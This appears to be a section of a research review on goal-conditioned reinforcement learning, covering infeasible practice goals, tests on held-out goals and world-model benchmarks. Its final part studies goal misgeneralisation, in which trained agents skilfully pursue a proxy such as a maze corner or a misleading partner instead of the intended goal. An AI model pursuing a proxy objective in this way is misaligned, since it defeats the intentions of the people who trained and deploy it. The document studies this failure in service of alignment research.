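As an illustration, suppose that 8% of a generator's samples are infeasible, about the combined rate in Zhao's experiment, and that each has a tenth of the density of a feasible sample. Weighting every sample by the inverse of its density counts the infeasible ones ten times as heavily, and their share becomes

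(0.08 × 10) / (0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × 1) = 0.80 / 1.72 ≈ 47%

Nearly half of the practice goals are now impossible, although the generator is no worse than before. A milder correction, weighting by the inverse square root of density, would raise the share only to about 22%. Always pursuing the rarest of 100 samples would almost always mean pursuing an impossible goal, because the chance that all 100 are feasible is only about 0.02%. This calculation is consistent with MEGA's very poor results when Hu and colleagues let it choose goals outside its buffer.

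Skew-Fit's reweighting step cannot introduce impossible goals because it only assigns weights to recorded states. Impossible goals can return when Skew-Fit fits its next generative model, because samples from that model can be blends of real images that match no real state. Drawing goals directly from the reweighted states, as Skew-Fit did in its lifting and door tasks, prevents this.

### Recorded states can be out of reach too

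Reweighting recorded states does not rule out goals that are real but unreachable from the agent's current state. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sealed rooms. The agent starts each episode in one of them, less often in the second. Squares in the second room are therefore rarer in the record, so a rule based only on rarity will keep choosing them even when the agent starts in the first room and cannot reach them.

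SUN scores each recorded goal by

score(g) = V(s, g) / n_g

where n_g is the number of visits to g, and V(s, g) is a value between 0 and 1 that falls as the goal becomes harder to reach. Suppose the agent is in the first room. A square in the second room has two past visits and a value of 0, so it scores 0. A distant square in the first room has 10 visits and a value of 0.5, so it scores 0.05. The agent's current square has 1,000 visits and a value of 1, and scores only 0.001. SUN picks the distant square. MEGA's reachability cutoff has a similar purpose, but SUN's product needs no separate threshold.

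If V is exact, an unreachable goal always scores zero, no matter how rare it is. A learned V makes mistakes, especially early in training. Even so, in two grid worlds with unreachable areas, an agent that scored goals by both V and rarity chose unreachable ones about an eighth as often as an agent that used rarity alone, averaged over 20 seeds.

A goal can also become impossible partway through an episode. One of the grid worlds has a room that the agent can enter by accident and then cannot freely leave. SUN therefore compares the goal's current value with its value when SUN chose it, and picks a new goal if the value has dropped. Keeping one goal for the whole episode worked less well in this environment.

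Across all but one of the test environments, SUN covered an average of about 86% of the goal space during training, compared with 79% for AdaGoal, the stronger of the two earlier goal-selection methods in the comparison. In the grid worlds, every method in the main comparison eventually visited every reachable square, but SUN visited them more evenly. These measurements support the idea that rejecting unreachable goals helps exploration, but they do not show how often an agent would reach a goal that a user requested.

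### Adding physics to the image model

Nguyen and colleagues try to prevent RIG from generating impossible scenes. Their autoencoder splits each latent into one part for objects' positions and motion and another for their appearance. The decoder combines a neural network with physical relationships that stay fixed during training, and a penalty discourages latents that violate them. The constraints for reaching are the robot's joint limits. Those for pushing are contact, friction and conservation of momentum, and picking up an object adds gravity and collisions.

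To choose a practice goal, the algorithm scores several random latents for physical plausibility and for reachability from the current state. It then samples one with probability proportional to the product of its two scores. The plausibility score is meant to make nonexistent states less likely to be chosen, and the reachability score is meant to do the same for both nonexistent states and real states that are out of reach.

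The experiments measured the final distance between the robot or object and its goal. The learning curves and the summary of final results give different estimates of the improvement over RIG:

| Task | Reduction in distance, learning curves | Reduction in distance, summary of results |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 55% | 45% |
| Pushing | 64% | 10% |
| Picking and placing | 46% | 13% |

Only the gain in reaching is large in both.

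Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gains to more achievable goals, but they did not measure what share of goals was infeasible with either method. The new autoencoder also changes the latents the policy receives, so the improvement could come from a better description of the scene. Testing the new autoencoder with RIG's original goal sampling would help separate these explanations.

### Recognising impossible goals and reaching more possible ones

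There is good evidence, at least in grid worlds, that training on impossible goals helps an agent recognise them. Zhao's evaluator estimated distances to impossible goals more accurately when its training included such goals, and the planners then chose them less often. Because the evaluator does not train the policy, the extra success on new grids probably comes mainly from better choices of subgoal, not from new skills for reaching goals.

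There is no comparable evidence that attempting impossible goals helps a policy reach more of the possible ones. With a sparse reward, such attempts give the policy nothing to learn from unless relabelling replaces the goal. Even PEG, which sometimes sets impossible goals to aid exploration, does not train its policy to reach them.

Results from training on generated goals can overstate how much impossible goals help, because most generated goals are feasible. With LEAP in the sword-and-shield world, a mixture with half generated goals achieved the highest success on new tasks. Zhao suggests that the mixture did so by improving the estimates for feasible goals. If about 92% of generated goals are feasible, as the rates for Skipper's generator imply, this benefit comes from ordinary practice on feasible goals.

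*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* tries to avoid impossible goals when training a policy from fixed recordings. It trains a classifier to recognise which goals are reachable from a given state, using later states from the same trajectory as positive examples. It treats all other state-goal pairs as unlabelled, because a goal may be reachable even if no recorded trajectory connects it to that state. It then trains the policy more often on goals that the classifier rates as reachable.

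Recognising impossible goals has a drawback if the agent uses it to choose practice goals. Zhao's evaluator estimates what the current policy can reach, so it may not distinguish an impossible goal from one the policy has not yet learned to reach. Rejecting both does little harm when the agent is choosing a subgoal for immediate use, since the policy would fail either way. During training, rejecting both could remove the goals at the edge of its ability that the agent most needs to practise.

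## What happens on held-out goals as practice widens

Most goal-proposing methods, including Skew-Fit and MEGA, are tested in the environment where the agent trained, and the agent may already have passed through many of the states it has to reach. These tests measure how much of a known environment the agent can reach, but they provide little evidence about whether wider practice reduces failure on goals that the practice still leaves out.

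### Designing a held-out test

A direct test would hold out a set of goals from all training, train several agents on progressively wider ranges of practice goals, and compare their failure rates on the held-out set. The agents should have the same network and the same number of environment steps and updates.

Held-out goals have to be excluded from relabelling too. A robot that is never given the goal of opening a drawer may still knock one open by accident, and relabelling would turn that accident into practice at opening drawers.

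Equal budgets matter because practicing more goals within the same budget leaves fewer attempts at each. In 10,000 episodes, an agent can attempt 100 goals 100 times each, or 1,000 goals ten times each. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes this tension in robot training, where the data must span the variety the user cares about, but more varied environments may lower the policy's performance.

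The result also depends on where the held-out goals are. If they are scattered among practised goals, the network only has to interpolate. Withholding a whole region is a harder test, as Schaul and colleagues found when they held out the fourth room of their maze.

Finally, the test needs one definition of success. In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) distinguish three in common use. An agent may earn reward for every step it spends at the goal, for being there at one exact time, or for arriving at any time before a deadline. They prove that the best policy can differ between these definitions. In their example, an agent can jump across a river, which rarely works, or walk to a bridge, which takes longer. If the deadline is too short to cross by the bridge, the agent can only succeed by jumping.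 LEXA's kitchen test counted success only at the last step of an episode, while other experiments count any moment at the goal, so their failure rates are not directly comparable.

### Experiments that withhold goals

*Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (Veeriah, Oh and Singh, 2018) came close to this design. The agent could move between two rooms, open the door between them with a switch, and push a block around. Each goal was one of 5,728 possible images of the scene. In one experiment, the researchers randomly withheld some of these goals, so the agent could neither pursue them nor use them in its updates.

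The agent learned to reach about 60% of the goals withheld from practice. When no goals were withheld, it mastered essentially all of them after about 3 million steps. Because the researchers chose the withheld goals at random, most of them probably resembled goals the agent had practised. Withholding a whole region of goals could have produced more failures.

An agent that chose its goals at random and one that chose them by learning progress both reached about 60% of the withheld goals. This is weak evidence that goal choice does not matter, because the agents differed only in the goals they pursued, while every update in both used goals drawn uniformly from the images the agent had recorded, excluding the withheld ones. A third agent, with the same network and number of updates, learned only about the goal it was pursuing. It reached essentially none of the withheld goals, but it also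 struggled with the goals it had practised.

In *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference* (2022), networks learned from demonstrated movements to 25, 13, 7 or 4 positions along a line, then had to reach ten untrained positions on the same line. Their accuracy was stable with seven or more training positions. This suggests the benefit of extra coverage can level off quickly when goals vary in only one dimension. However, the networks with fewer training positions also had fewer demonstrations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of coverage from the effect of having more data.

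*Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricted a robot's practice goals to one quadrant of its workspace and drew test goals from all four. Both learning methods tested performed worse than they did after practising across the whole workspace. This supports wider practice, but practising across the whole workspace leaves no test region held out. The method with rotational symmetry built into its network handled the restriction better, since it could apply what it had learned in one quadrant to the others.

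Coverage may also affect which goals an agent seeks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on more varied goal features pursued more goals.

### Unseen goals from fixed recordings

Learning from fixed recordings makes it easier to hold coverage constant, because every method can receive the same data. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses this setup to compare how well different methods reach goals missing from the recordings.

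The first experiment used a point moving on a plane. Nearly all the recorded journeys and goals lay on the upper half of a circle with a radius of 10 units, while the test goals lay all the way around that circle and another with a radius of 20. The best policy is always to move straight towards the goal, so an agent that learns this rule can reach any test goal. Plain behaviour cloning learned the rule from clean expert recordings but copied the errors in noisy ones. A conservative method, which lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions, stayed in the upper half when trained on clean expert data. Weighted cloning, which copies good actions more often than bad ones, worked well with every dataset.

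The main benchmark had 26 simulated tasks in nine groups, in which a robot had to reach, push, slide or pick up an object, or position the fingers of a robotic hand. In one group, the recordings showed only objects and goals on the right side of the table, and the tests also started objects or placed goals on the left. Other groups went from near goals in training to far ones in testing, or from low goals to high ones. Of the 26 tasks, 17 fell outside the training range. Each method was tested on 200 random goals per task, with five seeds.

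Yang and colleagues built their method, GOAT, by adding components to behaviour cloning one at a time. The table gives average success on the 17 unfamiliar tasks.

| Component added | Success | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning alone | 21.7% | |
| Relabelling with goals reached later | 28.8% | 7.1 |
| More weight on better actions | 53.1% | 24.3 |
| Discarding the worst actions | 62.1% | 9.0 |
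| Several value functions | 63.4% | 1.3 |
| More weight on uncertain state-goal pairs | 67.9% | 4.5 |
| More cautious value estimates | 70.9% | 3.0 |

The failure rate on unfamiliar tasks fell from 78% to 29% without any new recordings. Of the 49.2 points gained, 11.6 came from relabelling and the uncertainty weight, which change which goals the policy practises, and 33.3 came from choosing better actions to copy. These shares might change if the components were added in another order.

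The final version succeeded 91% of the time on familiar goals, but unfamiliar goals remained harder. The difference varied greatly between tasks. Almost every attempt to reach to the untrained left side succeeded, while success at sliding an object fell from 77% for near goals to 25% for far ones. Reaching left mirrors a movement the arm was already trained to make, but sliding an object farther probably requires a harder push than most pushes in the recordings.

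There is also a theoretical argument for even coverage. Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far a cloned policy can fall short of an expert on the test goals:

shortfall ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · [ imitation error + expert gap + shift + sampling error ]

R_max is the largest possible reward. The imitation error measures how badly the policy copies its chosen examples, and the expert gap is how far those examples are from expert behaviour. The shift is the difference between the training and test distributions of states and goals, and the sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows. If nothing is known about the test goals, spreading the training data evenly gives the smallest worst-case shift, which is a reason to give rare state-goal pairs more weight, as GOAT does using the disagreement between its value functions.

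The argument is of little use for a region with no recordings. GOAT's weights, like Skew-Fit's, apply only to recorded states. So if every training goal is on the right and every test goal is on the left, the shift is 2, its maximum, whatever the weights. The limit is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, the factor in front of the brackets is 20,000, although no policy can fall short by more than 100.

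Weighting still helped in practice, possibly for another reason. The uncertainty weight was larger for pairs in which the state and goal were far apart, and for pairs that the policy copied badly. The policy therefore got more practice at long, difficult journeys, which unfamiliar goals often require.

Good pre-training also made later practice more efficient. Agents that had trained only on the right side of the table were then allowed to practise over the whole table. Most learned faster than an agent starting from scratch, and GOAT learned fastest.

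### Changing how the agent represents a goal

Giving the policy a more useful description of its goal can also improve results without widening practice. Park and colleagues' dual goal representation describes a goal by how many steps it takes to reach from each state. In a corridor of three squares, the goal at the far end becomes the list 2, 1, 0. Two photographs of the same arrangement under different lighting should have the same description, because lighting does not affect how many steps the arrangement takes to reach.

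A real environment has too many states for a complete list, so the practical method learns two vectors, ψ(s) for a state and φ(g) for a goal, and trains their product to predict a value based on the number of steps between them:

V(s, g) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(g)

The policy then receives φ(g) in place of the original goal.

On 13 tasks that supplied positions instead of images, the new representation raised average success from 34% to 41% with one standard learning algorithm and the same recordings. In a task with two cubes, success rose from 35% to 60%. The results with images were less consistent. The new representation matched or beat the alternatives on five of seven tasks, but success fell from 22% to zero on one button puzzle and from 65% to zero on another. Park and colleagues suspect that it failed because it had to process the goal image separately from the current one. The original method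 also failed when they made it process the two images separately.

Most of these tests use goals within the recorded environment. To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers added random noise to the test goals in three environments, and the new representation was more robust than the original one. A noisy goal is a new input, but it still refers to much the same state. The result is therefore evidence that the new representation handles corrupted goal descriptions better, but it doesn't show how the representation would handle a region or combination missing from the recordings.

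### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

Nam and colleagues designed AnyGoal, the benchmark behind their world-model experiments, to isolate new combinations. It takes four familiar tasks and adds eight variants with different aims:

- In TwoRoom, an agent passes through a gap to reach a target. In the variant, it follows a triangular route.
- In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The variants are to avoid the block, to lay it across the target at a new angle, and to push it away from the target.
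- In Insert-Peg, an arm puts a peg into a slot. It must instead move around the box without touching the peg, or pull the peg out.
- In Cube, an arm picks up a cube and moves it. It must instead move without touching the cube, or grip the cube by opposite edges.

The researchers checked that each factor, such as the arm's position, the block's angle or the action, stayed within its usual range in the training data. They also measured how often the full combinations of factors fell in well-covered parts of that data, to confirm that the variants included rare combinations.

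Five world models were trained on images from the original tasks. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict latents, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate images. Three other models received the true positions of the agent and objects, and the table includes the one that performed best on Push-T. With each model, a planner had 50 steps to reach a state 25 steps ahead in a recorded trajectory. The table shows the planner's success rates over three seeds, in per cent.

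| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100 |
| Follow a route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| **Push-T** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 93 |
| Avoid the block | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Lay the block across the target | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 71 |
| Push the block away | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 81 |
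| **Insert-Peg** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 74 |
| Avoid the peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 92 |
| Pull the peg out | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17 |
| **Cube** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 30 |
| Move without the cube | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 95 |
| Grip the cube by its edges | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 19 |

The task of avoiding the T-shaped block shows that a model can fail because of how it represents images. Planning with true positions succeeded every time, so the movement itself was easy to predict, yet success with DINO-WM fell from 74% to 11%. Positions that are familiar separately can produce an unfamiliar image together, and an encoder may represent that image incorrectly. Sensorimotor World Model, whose training requires that the agent's action can be recovered from its latents, kept its 85% success rate on this task but fell to 32% when the planner had to lay the block across the target.

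Handling objects remained difficult even with true positions, and success ranged from 74% at inserting the peg to 17% at pulling it out. To check whether predictions depended on the action, Nam and colleagues also changed the action while holding the state fixed. The predictions changed less where the expert nearly always acted the same way.

The ratio of a model's error on a new task to its error on the original task can be close to 1 because the model was poor from the start. For the cube gripped by its edges, the true-position model in the table had an error about 940 times its error on the original task, but the original error was only 0.000056, so the new one was about 0.053. Another true-position model had a ratio of 0.58, but its original error was already 0.052. Planning with either model succeeded in 19% of attempts.

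Lower prediction error did not guarantee better planning either. In the route-following task, DriftWorld's prediction error fell to about a hundredth of its original level, but planning success dropped from 90% to 73%.

AnyGoal provides strong evidence that a model can encounter every part of a problem in training and still fail when those parts are combined. It doesn't show how quickly these failures decrease as practice widens, because it never varied the coverage of the training data. It also tests world models with a planner, so a goal-conditioned policy trained on the same recordings might fail on different tasks.

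### Why practice cannot include every combination

Practising every arrangement becomes impractical with only a few objects. If each object can be in ten positions, three objects have 10³ = 1,000 arrangements and six have 10⁶ = 1,000,000. At ten seconds per attempt, a robot could try every arrangement once in less than three hours with three objects, but would need about 116 days with six. Practising how to get from each arrangement of six objects to every other would take about a trillion attempts and over 300,000 years.

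Better goal selection cannot remove this limit. An agent that completes 100,000 episodes, each with a different goal, has practised no more than 10% of the arrangements of six objects. Relabelling adds the arrangements it passes through, and methods such as TD-Aug add combinations it could reach, but the agent will not have practised getting from one arrangement to another for most pairs of arrangements.

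Nam and colleagues argue that an agent may not need to practise them. What happens to one object usually depends on a few nearby things, such as whether the gripper is touching it, and seldom on the whole scene. They express this as

z′_k = T_{k,r}(u_k)

where z′_k is one part of the next state, such as the position of a cup, and u_k contains only the parts of the current state and action that affect it. The rule T also depends on r, the kind of interaction, such as free movement, contact or grasping. If training covers the relevant values of u_k, a model can in principle predict the cup's movement in an arrangement it has never seen.

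If at most two of the six objects affect each other at any time, there are only 1,500 local arrangements (100 for each of the 15 pairs) instead of a million complete ones. Each complete arrangement the robot tries also provides an example for all 15 pairs.

The argument depends on the strong conditions that the model has learned the correct local rules and can recognise which kind of interaction is taking place. Nam and colleagues prove a conditional result but do not test it by training models on locally complete data. Some of their tasks also fall outside the result. For example, gripping a cube by its edges is a new kind of contact, so familiar positions and actions do not provide the local experience that the result depends on.

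Another 1,000 arrangements of objects that never touch may therefore teach a robot little about contact, while a few varied grasps could help it in many scenes. If coverage is measured by, for example, the entropy of goal positions, the extra arrangements would increase it, but the grasps might barely change it.

### Training with a single hard goal

One result appears to contradict the whole case for wide practice. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024), an agent pursued the same difficult goal in every episode, without rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. It still learned more successfully than an agent that practised goals of varying difficulty.

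Both agents used contrastive reinforcement learning. This method takes a recorded state and action, and trains a network to distinguish a state that really came later in the trajectory from states that came from other trajectories. The network's score is the product of two learned vectors:

score(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

After training, the score is high if g is much more likely to follow this state and action than to occur in general. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores.

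The agents had to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins, insert a peg into a hole, or find the way through a spiral maze. A policy that acted at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each robot task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. With a single commanded goal, the agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze.

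The comparison agent drew its goals uniformly from a human-designed set of easy, medium and hard goals. Over five seeds, it had considerably lower success rates on the hard goal in all four environments. It spent some of its episodes on easier goals, and this practice did not help enough with the hard goal to make up for the time it took.

Although the single-goal agent was commanded to reach only one goal, its policy learned about many goals by training on states from its own recordings, much as an agent with relabelling does. Performance got worse when Liu and colleagues trained the policy only on the hard goal, using data collected in the same way. Wider practice usually combines commanding many goals with learning about them. In this experiment, the agent could find the hard goal without being commanded to reach others, but learning about many goals still helped.

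The learning algorithm was also essential. Other algorithms given the same single goal rarely reached it, except for one that succeeded in the spiral maze. Contrastive learning was much less effective when one network took the state, action and goal together instead of encoding the goal as a separate vector.

### How one goal can lead to exploration

At first, nobody could explain why this agent explored so well, since nothing in its training explicitly rewards novelty. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, trace the exploration to how the learned vectors change. They show that, under certain assumptions, the policy behaves as if it received this reward in every state:

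r(s) = ψ(s) · ψ(g)

The reward is high when the current state's vector resembles the goal's. Before training, all states have similar vectors, so they all resemble the goal. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, the network learns to tell those states apart, and they resemble the goal less.

As a simplified example, suppose three rooms all start with a similarity of 0.9. The agent searches the first without finding the goal, and that room's similarity falls to 0.2. The other two now have higher similarity, so the agent heads for one of them. Once it finds the goal, training raises the similarity of the states along the successful route, and the agent keeps returning.

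Experiments support this account. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the states the agent visited most became the least similar to the goal before its first successes and the most similar afterwards. When the researchers gave part of a maze the same vector as the goal, the agent made detours to visit it. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided it. The effect also appeared without a neural network, when the researchers stored a vector for each state in a table. Learning took about 100 times as much data when they replaced the vectors with a table of separate similarity scores.

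The explanation also suggests why varied goals can hinder exploration. When the agent drew its goals uniformly in a four-room maze, frequently visited states remained too similar to the hard goal, and the agent explored poorly. This finding applies to contrastive learning with uniformly drawn goals. Methods such as MEGA and PEG instead choose goals to encourage exploration, and neither experiment compared these methods with training on a single goal.

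Giving agents an impossible goal produced mixed results. When Liu and colleagues set an unreachable position in a maze as the goal, the agent tried to get there, became stuck and left much of the maze unexplored. Bastankhah and colleagues used a random vector as the goal in their tabular version, and their agent eventually searched all four rooms. The results may differ because a position, unlike a random vector, ties the goal to one part of the maze.

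Much longer tasks seem to need intermediate goals again. Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, trained a robot to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or a curriculum of goals. Their method calculates intermediate points between the vectors for the current state and the goal, and the policy pursues these points in turn. It uses more points when the goal is harder to reach, and performance fell substantially when the number was fixed. The agent therefore benefited from goals it generated itself, without needing people to supply easier ones for practice.

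None of this shows how a single-goal agent would perform on other goals, because Liu and colleagues measured success only on the goal they had commanded throughout training. In some tests they moved the lid or the peg by up to 5 cm along each axis, either at the start of an episode or partway through, but kept the goal the same. The single-goal agent coped better than the multi-goal agent in three of four of these comparisons. The agent's recordings also become less varied once it succeeds, because it stops exploring and repeats what works. If a user wanted the block in a different corner of the bin, the agent might have learned how to put it there during its early exploration, or it might never have tried.

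## Failures that more practice goals do not address

An agent can have all the skills it needs for a new goal and still fail because it has learned to pursue the wrong thing. Suppose a simulated mouse trains in thousands of different mazes and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is always in the top right corner. A policy that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the corner take the same route and earn the same reward in every maze. Ten thousand more episodes of this kind would not favor either policy or show which one the agent has learned, because the two behave differently only when the cheese is somewhere else.

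### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). When they placed the cheese at random after training, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They were the first to demonstrate the problem experimentally, and they originally called it objective robustness failure. They took the name goal misgeneralisation from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which added further examples and a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. Under that definition, an agent's goal has misgeneralised when the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting but behaves as if it had a different one.

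One of the examples shows that varied goals are not enough. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed at random every episode, and it trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is ordinary incompetence. Throughout training, following the partner had earned reward whatever the correct order was.

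Most of these agents had a single fixed reward and received no goal as input, but a goal-conditioned agent can make the same mistake about what its input means. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever a robot opens a drawer. Every recorded image of an open drawer then also shows a lit lamp, and the policy may learn to respond to the lamp. Skew-Fit and LEXA build their practice goals from recorded images, so their goals preserve this correlation however evenly they cover the robot's experience. An image model might generate an open drawer beside an unlit lamp, but the robot cannot reach that goal while the wiring stays the same. If the user later disconnects the lamp and asks for an open drawer, the robot may leave the drawer shut.

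Better skills can make the outcome worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a world model, which predicts how the world changes, and a reward model, which predicts what earns reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the world model helps the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

### How rare the separating situations can be

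Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalized the problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call each version of an environment a level and compare the true goal with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount, C. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets afterwards. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

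Failures in rare levels, like failures on rare practice goals, barely lower the average score that ordinary training maximises. If the cheese is worth 1 point and lies away from the corner in 1% of mazes, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever α is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy.

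Their alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. The regret of policy π in level θ is the return it gives up compared with the best policy for that level:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The corner-seeking policy has a regret of about 1 in any maze where it misses the cheese, no matter how rare such mazes are. An adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret will therefore keep presenting these mazes until the policy changes. In theory, a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels.

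Picking the levels with the lowest return would not work. When the researchers tried this, mazes with unreachable cheese usually filled about 80% of the adversary's store. These mazes have zero regret because no policy could do better in them.

The experiments used three grid worlds. The baseline, domain randomisation, drew training levels at random from a fixed mixture. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in that mixture from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for reference. They then tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing.

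| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share at which random training generalised correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

At lower shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels, and in the distinguishing ones they pursued the proxy.

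The researchers tested two adversarial methods. One, robust prioritised level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on those. The other, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to produce similar ones. With the cheese in the corner, both methods generalised correctly when 1% of the levels in the mixture were distinguishing, and some versions did so with less. The strongest version combined ACCEL with a program that calculated the best possible return in each level. It was robust in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even one in 100,000.

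Such a program is seldom available outside small grid worlds. The practical versions estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current return from the highest return it had ever achieved in that level. Each failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low, and in the keys and chests environment, ACCEL did worse than random training. The distinguishing levels there contain few chests, so the agent seldom earns a high return by chance. Its best return therefore stays low, and the estimated regret is too low to show how much the agent still has to learn.

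A method that only selects levels also cannot help if the mixture contains no distinguishing ones. ACCEL overcame this when its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. Even then, if the designer's reward is also wrong in these unusual levels, more training in them will not teach the intended goal.

Longer training was a poor substitute for more distinguishing levels. In the cheese-on-a-dish task, when 0.1% of training levels were distinguishing, random training gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower shares, random training still performed worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the adversarial methods did after 200 million.

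### Variety that separates the goal from its proxies

Useful variety comes from situations where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy lead to different results. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on games that generate a new layout for every level to encourage generalisation. In one of them, CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to run right rather than seek the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. At that rate, 10,000 episodes would include about 200 that help distinguish the two goals, while a million episodes with the coin always at the end would include none.

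Widening the range of goals helps if it happens to break the correlation. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents became more likely to seek cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The entropy of the goal positions rises as soon as the region grows, so using it to measure progress would overstate the early gains.

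Sometimes training lacks variety in situations rather than in goals. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them, with shields available for protection. The reward was always the same, but the length of training episodes varied. In 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always present, and the agents learned to value shields too highly. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200 steps, because both had practised in situations without monsters.

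### Which features an agent pursues

If two features always appear together in training, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent follows. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Brown and Young studied this with objects that had a colour and a shape. Each agent trained in random mazes to reach one object, such as a red cross, and some then trained on a second object. This produced 108 agents, and training others with irrelevant objects in the maze brought the total to 298.

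The researchers then put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been training goals, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. Training had not directly constrained these choices, yet they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and the scores correctly predicted about 90% of the clear preferences in pairs they had held back.

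Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest, which was also the colour of the walls. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects. Both had learned to reach a red object of a particular shape, and training did not require either to separate colour from shape.

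Earlier goals also continued to affect what agents sought. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the second goal's other feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

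To predict these preferences, Brown and Young built a model that assigns a value to each feature and simulates how each stage of training changes that value. The model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. When an agent clearly preferred one object, the model predicted which one 87.7% of the time, or 79.0% in a stricter comparison that left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7%. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored nearly as well as the full model, at 87.1% and 78.6%, so most of the predictive power came from knowing which features had appeared at any stage.

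These percentages describe the same agents that the researchers used to fit the model. When they instead fitted it to three-quarters of the training histories and tested it on the rest, its average error rose by only about 1%. It is less certain whether the pattern holds elsewhere. All the agents used the same kind of network and learning algorithm in one type of maze, with a single random seed each, and earlier research had already found that such networks favour shape over colour.

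The number of distinguishing levels needed in training also depends on how the environment presents a feature. In the dish experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately repeated the dish's position six times in the agent's input and gave the cheese's position only once. When they removed the repetition, even random training was somewhat robust with very few distinguishing levels. The 1% and 10% thresholds are therefore specific to these experiments, and a robot with a more conspicuous proxy might need more distinguishing levels.

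### When the goal generator and the reward share an error

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even with a perfect reward. Agents that generate their own goals face a further problem when the same learned encoding supplies both the goals and the reward, as RIG's autoencoder does. If the encoder leaves something out, the agent does not practise changing it and loses no reward for ignoring it.

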